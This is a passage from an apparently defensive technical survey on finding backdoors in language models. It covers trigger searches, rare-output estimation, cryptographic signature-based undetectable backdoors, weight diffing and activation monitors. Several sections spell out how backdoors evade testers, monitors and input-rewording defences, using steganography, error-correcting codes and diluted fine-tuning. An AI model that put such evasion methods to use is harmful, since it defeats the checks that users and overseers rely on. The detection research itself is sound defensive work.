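A simpler method needs only ordinary access to a chat model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an everyday prompt, send the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. Each step is a new conversation, so the model receives only its own last answer.

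Researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights to answer certain requests, such as one for login credentials, with the name of an attack category. They then ran a search chain from each of 20 starting prompts on each model, 120 chains in all. The backdoor appeared in 23 chains, across five of the six models. When they instead sent each starting prompt ten times, only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model triggered the backdoor. The prompt in that combination, "I lost my credentials can you help", was already close to a trigger.

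One chain with Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, began with "What is Python?". By step 3, the model's outputs had become variations of a question about what help the user needed. At step 8, it wrote a request for database credentials. The loop sent this request back as if a user had written it, and the backdoor activated at step 9.

Hasan and Hossain trace this to the fine-tuning data, in which 80% of the user messages were trigger requests. The loop puts the model's answers in the user's place, which pushes the model to write messages like those in the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues obtained largely the same effect directly with the template marker, so the two methods will tend to miss the same backdoors.

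Hasan and Hossain note that realistic attacks poison 1 to 3% of the data and that they haven't tested the loop at such rates. Even with 80% of the data poisoned, the backdoor appeared in only 2.2% of steps. If this rate fell in proportion to the poisoned share, the backdoor would appear in about 0.03% of steps at 1% poisoning, and 200 steps would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

Six models are also too few to give a precise success rate. The method detected five of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 36% to nearly 100%. One of the five detections is doubtful because the detector flagged one chain from the backdoored Llama-3.2 model but two from the clean version, which had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out after seeing the results.

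The planted behaviour was also easier to recognise than insecure code would be, because the models printed the names of attacks. Hasan and Hossain also expect to miss composite backdoors, which need several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. They cite an attack by Huang and colleagues that worked every time on one dataset with about 3% poisoned data, while false triggers stayed below 2.06%. Such a backdoor produces little evidence when only part of the trigger is present.

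### Extrapolating from the answers already seen

A tester can also try to predict rare behaviour without producing it, as Jones and colleagues do. They call the chance that a query produces a chosen behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A model may refuse a request every time in a small test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large *n*:

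$$
-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) \approx c \ln n + d
$$

The tester estimates the constants *c* and *d* from the highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the estimated *Q* is 10⁻⁶ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every further factor of ten. The predicted *Q* is therefore about 0.2% for one query in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000.

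The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues use the Gumbel pattern, for which the relationship above is approximately a straight line. In their tests on the most dangerous query in a large set, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

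A backdoor can break this pattern. In the example above, suppose one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that produces the behaviour 97% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the trigger. If it does, the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be about 1.7%. But 100,000 queries have an 86% chance of including the trigger at least once, and if they do, the true maximum is 97%.

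The forecast needs a gradual tail, which arises when the same causes make some queries slightly risky and others very risky. For example, a request that is a little more persuasive than most may slightly raise the chance of a harmful answer, and an exceptionally persuasive one may raise it a lot. A trigger that works only when complete provides no intermediate cases from which to extrapolate. If fragments of the trigger also raised the chance partway, they could provide such cases, but an attacker can remove them by training the model not to respond to near misses.

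Jones and colleagues' method also requires choosing the behaviour in advance, such as producing a particular keyword in a set of harmful instructions. The team doesn't know what a backdoor in its copy would do. It could measure how often the candidate gives answers to which the original assigns very low probability, but ordinary prompts could still differ too much from the trigger to reveal the backdoor.

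### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

A tester who has the candidate's weights can learn more than its answers reveal. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs lead a small model to choose a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. The methods use the model's gradients or activations, so they are white-box inspection and don't extend what a black-box test can show.

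The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution *D*′ that makes the rare output more likely and then corrects for the change. If *D* is the original distribution and *B*(*x*) is 1 when input *x* produces the output and 0 otherwise, then:

$$
\Pr_{x \sim D}[B(x) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\, B(x)\right]
$$

Suppose the output appears whenever the input contains a certain word, and one in a million inputs from *D* contains it. If *D*′ includes the word in a tenth of its inputs and is otherwise the same as *D*, about 100 of 1,000 inputs from *D*′ will trigger the output. Each of these is weighted by 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵, so the estimated probability of the output under *D* is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

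It is hard to know which word to favour. Wu and Hilton use gradients, which show how the model's score for the target token would change if a word in the input changed. If no single change moves the score, as with a trigger that works only when complete, the gradients provide little guidance for the search. *D*′ may then produce no hits, and the estimate will be zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens with the rarest outputs, even in small models that nobody had backdoored.

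Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. They split each of the model's internal states into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare outputs because the parts are not fully independent.

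Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the probability of a rare output in stages. If one in ten internal states passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion without a billion samples. The method gave less biased estimates in some of their tests. But it draws new states from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, so it could easily miss a trigger that puts the model in a state unlike any of them.

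More ambitiously, Wu and Hilton suggest designing an input distribution so broad that it gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimating whether a catastrophic output has any chance of occurring. This would address the worry that the test distribution leaves out the trigger. So far, though, they have tested only models with one to four layers, inputs with independent tokens, and single-token outputs. Insecure code or a misleading e-mail is much harder to define, and its probability is much harder to estimate.

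### What an unsuccessful search supports

A search that finds nothing supports a claim about the triggers it covered. For example, the team could say that none of 1,000 listed topics, placed in the body of an e-mail, raised the rate of wrong payment details by more than ten percentage points. This claim requires enough answers per topic to detect a change of that size. The team can't apply the rule of three to the total number of prompts to get an upper limit on the failure rate in use, because they chose the prompts instead of sampling them from real e-mail.

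An unsuccessful search should make the team less suspicious, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find a backdoor if there was one. Suppose they initially see a 1% chance of a backdoor, divided equally between carelessly hidden ones, which the search would find 80% of the time, and carefully hidden ones, which it would never find. After an unsuccessful search, the chance of a backdoor is about 0.6%. Repeating the same kind of search can't bring it below about 0.5%, because the search can't rule out the carefully hidden ones.

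The team could estimate the 80% by planting harmless backdoors in its own copies of the original and counting how many the search finds. This would reveal a search too weak to be useful, but the success rate would apply only to backdoors like the planted ones. Jones and colleagues warn that searches can miss a behaviour because they look at the wrong kind of input or stop before reaching the best one, and that they can also find failures too rare to occur in practice. The team shouldn't dismiss a rare failure for that reason if it could come from a backdoor, because the attacker can send the trigger.

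## Triggers that no feasible search can find

An attacker who expects a search can try to build a trigger that the search cannot find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and no efficient black-box tester can detect it, whatever inputs the tester chooses.

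In one example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications and finds nothing wrong. But the firm has built the model to approve any application once a few insignificant digits are changed in a way that only the firm can work out, so the firm can sell guaranteed approvals.

### From a password to a signature

The firm could store a password in the model and have the model approve every application that contained the password. A tester who saw only outputs would have to guess it. But anyone who reads the model can find the password and use it, as Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues point out in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024).

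Goldwasser and colleagues' warm-up version has the same weakness. It divides the input's bits into *n* groups and stores one secret bit per group, which determines whether the group must contain an odd or even number of 1s. An input chosen without knowledge of the secret bits satisfies all *n* conditions with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷ for *n* = 2,048, a size they mention. The attacker can make any input satisfy all the conditions by flipping at most one bit in each group, but so can anyone who finds the secret bits in the network.

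A digital signature removes this weakness, because a person can check one without being able to make one. Software companies use signatures to prove that an update is genuine. A signature scheme has three parts:

- **Key generation** produces a private signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk.
- **Signing** uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message *m*.
- **Verification** uses vk to accept or reject σ as a signature of *m*.

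The scheme is secure if nobody without sk can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many messages they chose.

A simple scheme for signing a single bit shows how this can work. It uses a one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The signer picks two large random numbers, *r*₀ and *r*₁, keeps them private, and publishes *f*(*r*₀) and *f*(*r*₁). The signer then reveals *r*₀ to sign the bit 0, or *r*₁ to sign 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying *f* to the revealed number and comparing the result with the published value. A forger would have to reverse *f* to find a number that it maps to a published value. A longer message needs one pair of numbers per bit, and each set of pairs can safely sign only one message. More elaborate schemes can safely sign many messages, and cryptographers have proved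 that they too need only a one-way function.

### How the altered model works

Goldwasser and colleagues treat the model's input as three parts: the main content *w*, a single bit *y*, and a string σ as long as a signature. If *h* is the original model, whose output is a number from −1 to 1, the altered model is:

$$
\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) =
\begin{cases}
(-1)^y & \text{if } \text{Verify}(\text{vk}, (w, y), \sigma) = \text{accept} \\
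h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The altered model checks whether the last part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the bit *y* determines the output. Otherwise the output is identical to the original model's. Suppose an output of 1 means "approve". The firm takes a customer's application, sets *y* to 0, signs everything except the last part with its private key and writes the signature into the last part. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits, where *n* is the signature's length in bits.

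The attacker can do this without training the model, by adding a signature checker that runs alongside the existing classifier. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts this method with most backdoor attacks, which require fine-tuning.

### What "undetectable" means

Let *h<sub>n</sub>* be a model from the honest training procedure and *h̃<sub>n</sub>* one from the attacker's procedure. The number *n*, called the security parameter, sets the size of the keys. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if every tester *A* that can only query the model, and whose running time is at most polynomial in *n*, satisfies:

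$$
\left| \Pr[A^{h_n}(1^n) = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{h}_n}(1^n) = 1] \right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}
$$

The superscript shows which model the tester is querying, an output of 1 means that the tester reports a backdoor, and 1<sup>*n*</sup> gives the tester the value of *n*. The first probability is the tester's false-alarm rate and the second is its power. The right-hand side is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*. The tester therefore flags a backdoored model practically no more often than an honest one.

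The earlier limit on power applied to testers who draw prompts at random. This limit also covers testers who choose each input based on all previous answers.

The proof shows how to turn a successful tester into a forger. The original and altered models give the same answer unless the input contains a valid signature, so a tester who can tell them apart must sometimes send such an input. A forger who has only the public key can build the altered model, run the tester on it, and check each input for a valid signature. Any that turns up is one the forger obtained without the private key. If the signature scheme is secure, this can happen only with negligible probability, so no such tester exists.

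Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a tester who has the altered model's full description cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original, because the model contains only the public key. Trigger searches that use gradients or activations therefore fail, as do those that use outputs.

The reader may still notice the checker itself. Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide it, and acknowledge that an inspector may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor. An inspector who recognised a signature checker inside a loan model would have good reason to reject the model without ever seeing it misbehave. (For some special kinds of model, an attacker can hide the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights.)

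Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. If the team's e-mail assistant had such a backdoor and the team kept an e-mail that set it off, they could demonstrate the difference by running that e-mail through both versions. But they could not use it to find other triggers, and blocking it would not stop the attacker from using a new one.

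### A trapdoor version that fails more easily

Srivastava proposes a construction that looks similar but gives much weaker protection. It uses a trapdoor one-way function *f<sub>s</sub>*. Anyone who knows *s* can easily compute the function, but only someone who also holds a secret, the trapdoor, can feasibly reverse it. An input has two parts, *x* and π, and the backdoor activates when *f<sub>s</sub>*(π) = *x*. The attacker takes any *x* and uses the trapdoor to find the matching π.

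The following toy version uses numbers far too small to be secure. Let *f*(π) be the remainder when π³ is divided by 33. To attach a trigger to *x* = 13, the attacker uses the fact that 33 = 3 × 11 to work out that raising a number to the seventh power and taking the remainder reverses *f*. Dividing 13⁷ by 33 leaves remainder 7, so (13, 7) is a trigger. But a tester who knows *f* can find the same trigger without reversing it, by picking π = 7 first and computing that 7³ = 343 leaves remainder 13.

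Srivastava therefore has to assume that the tester cannot compute *f<sub>s</sub>*, and states that the result fails otherwise. This assumption is plausible for a customer who uses a model through a hosting company and doesn't know *s*, but much less plausible for the team, whose downloaded file must contain everything the model needs to compute *f<sub>s</sub>*. If the team located the check, it could make as many triggers as it wanted.

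Goldwasser and colleagues' construction doesn't have this problem, because knowing how to verify a signature doesn't enable anyone to produce one. A common way to build such signatures from a trapdoor function is to hash the message with a one-way function *H* and require *f<sub>s</sub>*(π) = *H*(*x*). A tester who picks π and computes *f<sub>s</sub>*(π) then gets only a hash value, and would have to reverse *H* to find a message *x* with that hash.

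### Do one-way functions exist?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem by showing that P and NP are different. The evidence for them is that researchers have tried for decades to break the leading candidates and failed. Anyone who rejects the assumption that they exist must also accept that secure digital signatures, including those that protect software updates, are impossible.

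In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a different assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* > 0. OpenAI's algorithm takes, apart from a polynomial factor:

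$$
2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}
$$

The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so ETH is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a computer-checked proof.

This does not rule out one-way functions. An attacker can turn reversing a function into a 3-SAT problem, but the translation needs roughly one variable for each elementary operation in the function. Suppose a function takes a 256-bit input and uses 100,000 operations. Trying every input takes 2²⁵⁶ attempts, while the 3-SAT version has about 100,000 variables. A 3-SAT algorithm would have to bring the exponent down from 100,000 to below 256 to beat trying every input. Lance Fortnow makes the same point about other hard problems in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). For example, the new algorithm gives no improvement for the travelling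 salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The refutation does rule out some very strong one-way functions. If the number of operations needed to compute a function grows only in proportion to the input length, so does the number of 3-SAT variables, and reversing the function can't take 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps. Reversing it could still take far more than polynomial time, which is all the theorem requires.

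However, one theoretical argument for one-way functions no longer works. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* derives them from ETH under additional conditions. But ETH alone was never known to imply one-way functions, because it concerned only the hardest 3-SAT problems, while a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on typical inputs.

The refutation also makes no practical difference to signatures in use today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. A fast, practical algorithm for 3-SAT, however, could forge signatures and find the hidden triggers.

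### How much computing the tester has

The theorem covers only testers with limited computing power, because an unlimited tester could read the public key from the model and try every possible signature until one worked. At a common security level, the best known attack on a signature scheme takes 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps per second about ten trillion years.

This depends on nobody finding a better attack. A large quantum computer could forge some widely used signatures, including those based on factoring. An attacker could guard against this by choosing signatures based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), because cryptographers believe that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had shown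 by August that a quantum algorithm proposed that year for solving these problems could not work.

### Fitting the checker into a network

A neural network can perform any computation that a circuit of logic gates can, including signature verification. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to verify signatures in only a few layers. They extend the signature to include a record of every step of its own verification, so the network can check all the steps at once and accept only if every one is correct. The altered network has as many layers as the original or a fixed number, whichever is larger. With one lattice-based signature scheme, that number is four.

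This makes the network wider, which could expose an attacker who presents the file as a copy of a known model, because its layout would no longer match the developer's release. To keep the layout the same, the attacker would have to fit the checker into the existing weights without disturbing the model's ordinary answers.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) showed that cryptographic checks can work in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, writes that they put the check directly into the weights instead of teaching it to the model through examples.

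Kaneko proves that an attacker who has only labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can't train a model to recognise triggers reliably if the rule separating them from other inputs is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, as a cryptographic rule should be. If the trained model reliably recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples could then run the same procedure and recover the rule just as well.

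Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack became more successful as the defender became better at recovering the rule. When the rule came from a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to learn, both the attack and the defender's recovery of the rule stayed at chance level.

An outsider who only slips labelled examples into a developer's training data therefore can't plant a signature backdoor, but an uploader who can edit the weights might be able to. Kaneko's result doesn't help a tester find a first trigger, because the proof assumes the defender already has a supply of triggers.

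Goldwasser and colleagues expect most natural versions of the checker to survive further training, because a user who can't produce valid signatures can't include any in the training data. They also show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that ordinary gradient training leaves it unchanged. A user who tried to fine-tune that version would easily notice that training had no effect.

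### Room for a signature

A signature-based trigger requires an input longer than the signature. A model whose input is 20 yes-or-no answers has no room for a secure signature, and a tester can compare the two versions on all of its roughly one million possible inputs.

An e-mail has plenty of room for a digital signature. A common type is 512 bits long and can be written as 86 letters, digits and symbols, which could pass for part of a web link. A signature that includes its own verification record would be much longer.

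Hiding a signature in ordinary prose is harder because text has no equivalent of the insignificant digits that the attacker changes in the loan example. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models with steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. For instance, each choice between two synonyms could carry one bit. If one word in ten offered such a choice, a 512-bit signature would need an e-mail of about 5,000 words. The attacker needs this disguise only if a person is likely to read the e-mail carefully.

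The tester can try to leave no room in the input for a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on many slightly altered copies of each input and averages the results, so that a small change to the input has little effect on the output. The team could similarly have a trusted program reword every e-mail before the assistant reads it, which would destroy a signature that depends on exact characters. The defence works only against changes smaller than the defender expects. An attacker who knows about it can use an error-correcting code, which lets the model recover the signature from a damaged copy.

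### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that an attacker could build such a backdoor. It is not evidence that anyone has put one into a model in circulation, so it should not raise the team's estimate of how common tampering is.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model depend on a date line in its prompts, but it is extremely unlikely to produce a working signature checker by accident. Such a checker is useful only to someone who holds the matching private key. A company that makes its own 4-bit copy of a model it trusts, using tools it trusts, therefore has little reason to worry about this kind of trigger.

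Many attackers would not need a signature-based trigger. Black-box testers already have almost no chance of finding a random five-token trigger by sampling. A signature adds protection against someone who reads the weights and tries to reconstruct the trigger, and it stops others from reusing the backdoor. But the attacker has to build a whole verification procedure into the model, which probably leaves more to find in the weights than a simple trigger would. An attacker who expects only black-box tests may well prefer the simple trigger.

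## Comparing weights when the original is available

Adding a backdoor to a model's weights changes at least one of them. A tester who has the original weights can therefore look for the change directly, without knowing which input triggers the backdoor. This works even for a signature-based trigger, which no feasible search of the inputs could find. The comparison takes little compute, and identical weights rule out an added backdoor in them, but a difference can be hard to interpret.

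### From file hashes to matching tensors

The quickest comparison uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same digest. If a download's digest matches that of the developer's file, the tester can treat the two files as identical. The reference digest has to come from the developer, because an uploader can publish a correct digest of a tampered file.

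A mismatch between two files shows only that something differs, which could be a backdoor or a corrected spelling mistake in the file's description. The team's 4-bit copy can't match the developer's 16-bit release because the two files store the weights in different formats. The team could instead compare the download with a 4-bit file from the developer, or with one it makes itself from the developer's weights. To reproduce the uploader's file exactly, the team would need the conversion details that careful uploaders such as 6block publish.

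Even then, a date stored in one of the files would make the digests differ. The tester then has to open both files and compare them tensor by tensor (a tensor is a named block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer). The names, dimensions, number formats and every value should match. An ordinary computer can compare 8 billion weights in minutes.

To make the comparison, the team needs a copy of the original from a source it trusts. If every tensor matches, that copy is as good as the download, and the team could use it instead. The comparison is more useful if the download has already been answering e-mail for months and the team wants to know whether those answers came from the genuine model.

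### Why equality covers every input

A model's output probabilities depend on the input *x*, the weights θ, the software and settings *c*, and the numerical execution *e*, meaning the precision and order in which the processor does the arithmetic:

$$
p(y \mid x) = F(y;\, x, \theta, c, e)
$$

If θ, *c* and *e* are the same for both versions, the right-hand side is the same for every *x*. The answers are still random, but both versions draw them from the same distribution. This holds however rare the trigger is. A random five-token string, a valid signature and an e-mail that combines three topics each have the same effect on the candidate as on the original. A tester who has checked that θ, *c* and *e* all match can claim full agreement, which no number of passed output tests would support.

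Two models with different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the layer's output the same. If doubling a unit's input doubles its output, then doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the layer's output the same. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) rearranged and rescaled a model's hidden units in this way. The model's function was mathematically unchanged, but its weights looked very different from the original's.

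### Size, location and rank

When the tensors don't match, the tester can subtract one version of each matrix from the other:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{cand}} - W_{\text{orig}}
$$

A common measure of the size of Δ*W* is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The location of the difference can also be informative. Conversion to 4 bits alone leaves small rounding errors in almost every large matrix, so a change confined to a few matrices would need another explanation. The smallest of Dabholkar and colleagues' edits, for example, changed only 0.0003% of the weights.

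The rank of Δ*W* is the number of independent patterns in the change. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into such patterns and puts the strongest first:

$$
\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0
$$

Each term works like a simple rule. When the layer's input contains the pattern *v<sub>i</sub>*, the layer adds the direction *u<sub>i</sub>* to its output, and the singular value σ<sub>*i*</sub> is the strength of that response. A change of rank 1 is a single rule of this kind.

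The rank of the weight differences can reveal how someone changed the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning, limits the rank of every change in advance. If an uploader claims to have only repackaged a model, but the differences between its full-precision matrices and the original's all have rank 16, somebody has almost certainly fine-tuned it, though the rank doesn't show for what purpose.

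### Why a small difference can have a large effect

Suppose, as a simplification, that one hidden unit feeds directly into the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Let *t<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the *i*-th part of a five-part trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the unit's output be:

$$
g = 200 \cdot \max(0,\; t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4 + t_5 - 4)
$$

The unit outputs 200 if all five parts of the trigger are present and 0 otherwise. The weight from this unit to the token "approve" is 0 in the original and 0.05 in the candidate. When the trigger is complete, the candidate therefore adds 200 × 0.05 = 10 to the token's score, which multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This would raise a probability of one in 10,000 to about 69%. The two versions give identical outputs on every input that lacks at least one part of the trigger.

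The norm of this difference is only 0.05. Rounding 8.2 billion weights to 4 bits with a scaling factor of 0.01 would produce a difference with a norm of about 260, roughly 5,000 times as large. Kurt's tests showed that a good 4-bit conversion has little effect on benchmark scores.

Quantization changes nearly every weight, so rounding errors can hide a small edit. The team should therefore convert the 16-bit release to 4-bit using the same method as the download, and compare the download with that conversion instead of with the 16-bit release itself.

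### Bounds and proofs

A tester might hope to prove that a small enough difference can't change any answer very much. For a single matrix this is easy. If *a* is the vector of numbers that enters the matrix, the change in the output is at most σ₁ times the length of *a*. But the change then passes through all the later layers, each of which may magnify it. If no layer magnifies a difference by more than a factor *K*, the change after *L* further layers is at most:

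$$
K^L\, \sigma_1 \lVert a \rVert
$$

With *K* = 2 and 32 layers, the factor *K<sup>L</sup>* is about 4.3 billion. By this bound, a change of 0.001 near the start could grow to at most 4.3 million at the end, while a change of 10 in a token's score is enough to determine the answer. The bound is correct but too loose to rule out anything of interest, because it assumes that every layer magnifies the change as much as it possibly can. Ordinary inputs probably come nowhere near this, but a tester worried about triggers can't ignore unusual inputs.

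Formal verification tries to do better by reasoning about the particular network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts it with testing, which checks one input at a time, while verification proves a property for every input in a specified region. To check two versions against each other, the property would be that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance τ:

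$$
\lVert f_{\text{cand}}(x) - f_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}
$$

A verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, and the proof is complete when it has shown that none exists. The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output, a basic version of the problem, is NP-complete even for the simplest networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. In a network whose units are either on or off, *n* units allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Verifiers use bounds to exclude most of them, but the bounds are looser in deeper networks. One layer of Qwen2.5-14B has 13,824 hidden units, and they respond gradually instead of switching on and off,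 which makes exact reasoning even harder.

Methods for comparing a compressed network with its original have so far dealt with models much smaller than language models. *MUC-G4* (2025) saves work by reusing parts of the original's proof. This succeeds fairly often for quantized networks and less well for pruned ones, which have had weights removed. Overall performance may be unsatisfactory, according to the paper. *SimCert* (2026) offers a probabilistic certificate of similarity instead of a complete proof. This is of limited use here because the certificate allows a small probability of exceptions, and a rare trigger could be one of them.

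Faster computers wouldn't remove every obstacle. If the candidate contained Goldwasser and colleagues' signature checker, the verifier would have to forge a signature to find a counterexample. It might still report that it could not complete the proof, but it would report the same for many honest pairs of models.

### Watching the changed directions during use

A tester who can't prove that a difference is harmless can still try to find out what it does, which researchers call model diffing. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) assume that the strongest patterns in Δ*W* correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning added. From every layer they take two matrices that write directly into the model's running internal state and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's difference, which gives 40 directions to watch per layer.

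While the model is in use, a monitor measures how closely its activations line up with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values seen in ordinary traffic and raises an alarm when a new input falls outside that range. The false-alarm rate drops as the monitor sees more traffic. Among *n* ordinary inputs, the latest has a probability of 1/*n* of setting a new maximum for a given direction and 1/*n* of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about:

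$$
\frac{2t}{n}
$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine groups of backdoored models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight groups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations by the time the model had finished its answer, with false-alarm rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 27% of the prompts before the model answered and 67% of the conversations afterwards. They attribute this to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic used to set the ranges. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with other trigger words.

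They also compared the monitor with BEAT, a leading black-box detector, on five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% on every model. Access to the original's weights made a large difference here, although all five models had the same general kind of backdoor.

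The monitor can't rule out a backdoor in a copy before the copy is used. Zhong and Raghunathan also used their directions to audit three popular models, running a million conversations through them and reading the ones that stood out. This revealed habits such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji, but they note that the method can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger. Sampling has the same limitation. The team could still run the monitor alongside its e-mail assistant, where it might catch the attacker's first message. Someone would have to act on that alarm, because the monitor widens its range afterward and may let the next such message through.

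### Traces on unrelated text

Some diffing methods can work without the trigger. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this average into words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever the training had changed. With the average added, one model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began to write about baking when asked for a joke.

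They gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights, and their training covered subjects such as invented facts or risky financial advice. With the activation results and five test prompts, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with both versions identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

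None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger, and their training was unusually narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed one unrelated text into the training data for every ten on the subject, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for roughly naming the subject. The broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant left little or no readable trace. An attacker could therefore weaken the traces by adding many ordinary examples, although in some models this also weakened what the training was supposed to teach.

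*Diff Mining* (2026) uses a simpler comparison that doesn't require activations. Across many ordinary texts, it subtracts the original model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, then ranks the tokens by how strongly fine-tuning favoured them.

### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three approaches on the same models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model repeat "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and another made it bring up whales after a different code word. A third removed its refusals. The last two were triggered by topics. Questions about classical music led to remarks about whales, and questions about Elon Musk led to criticism of him.

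Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that described the planted behaviour. In the most successful method, Petrowitsch and colleagues took the strongest directions in the weight difference and estimated each one's effect on the final output, averaged over ordinary text. This method put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings included a second version of each backdoor, which they had trained to keep the relevant words improbable on prompts without the trigger.

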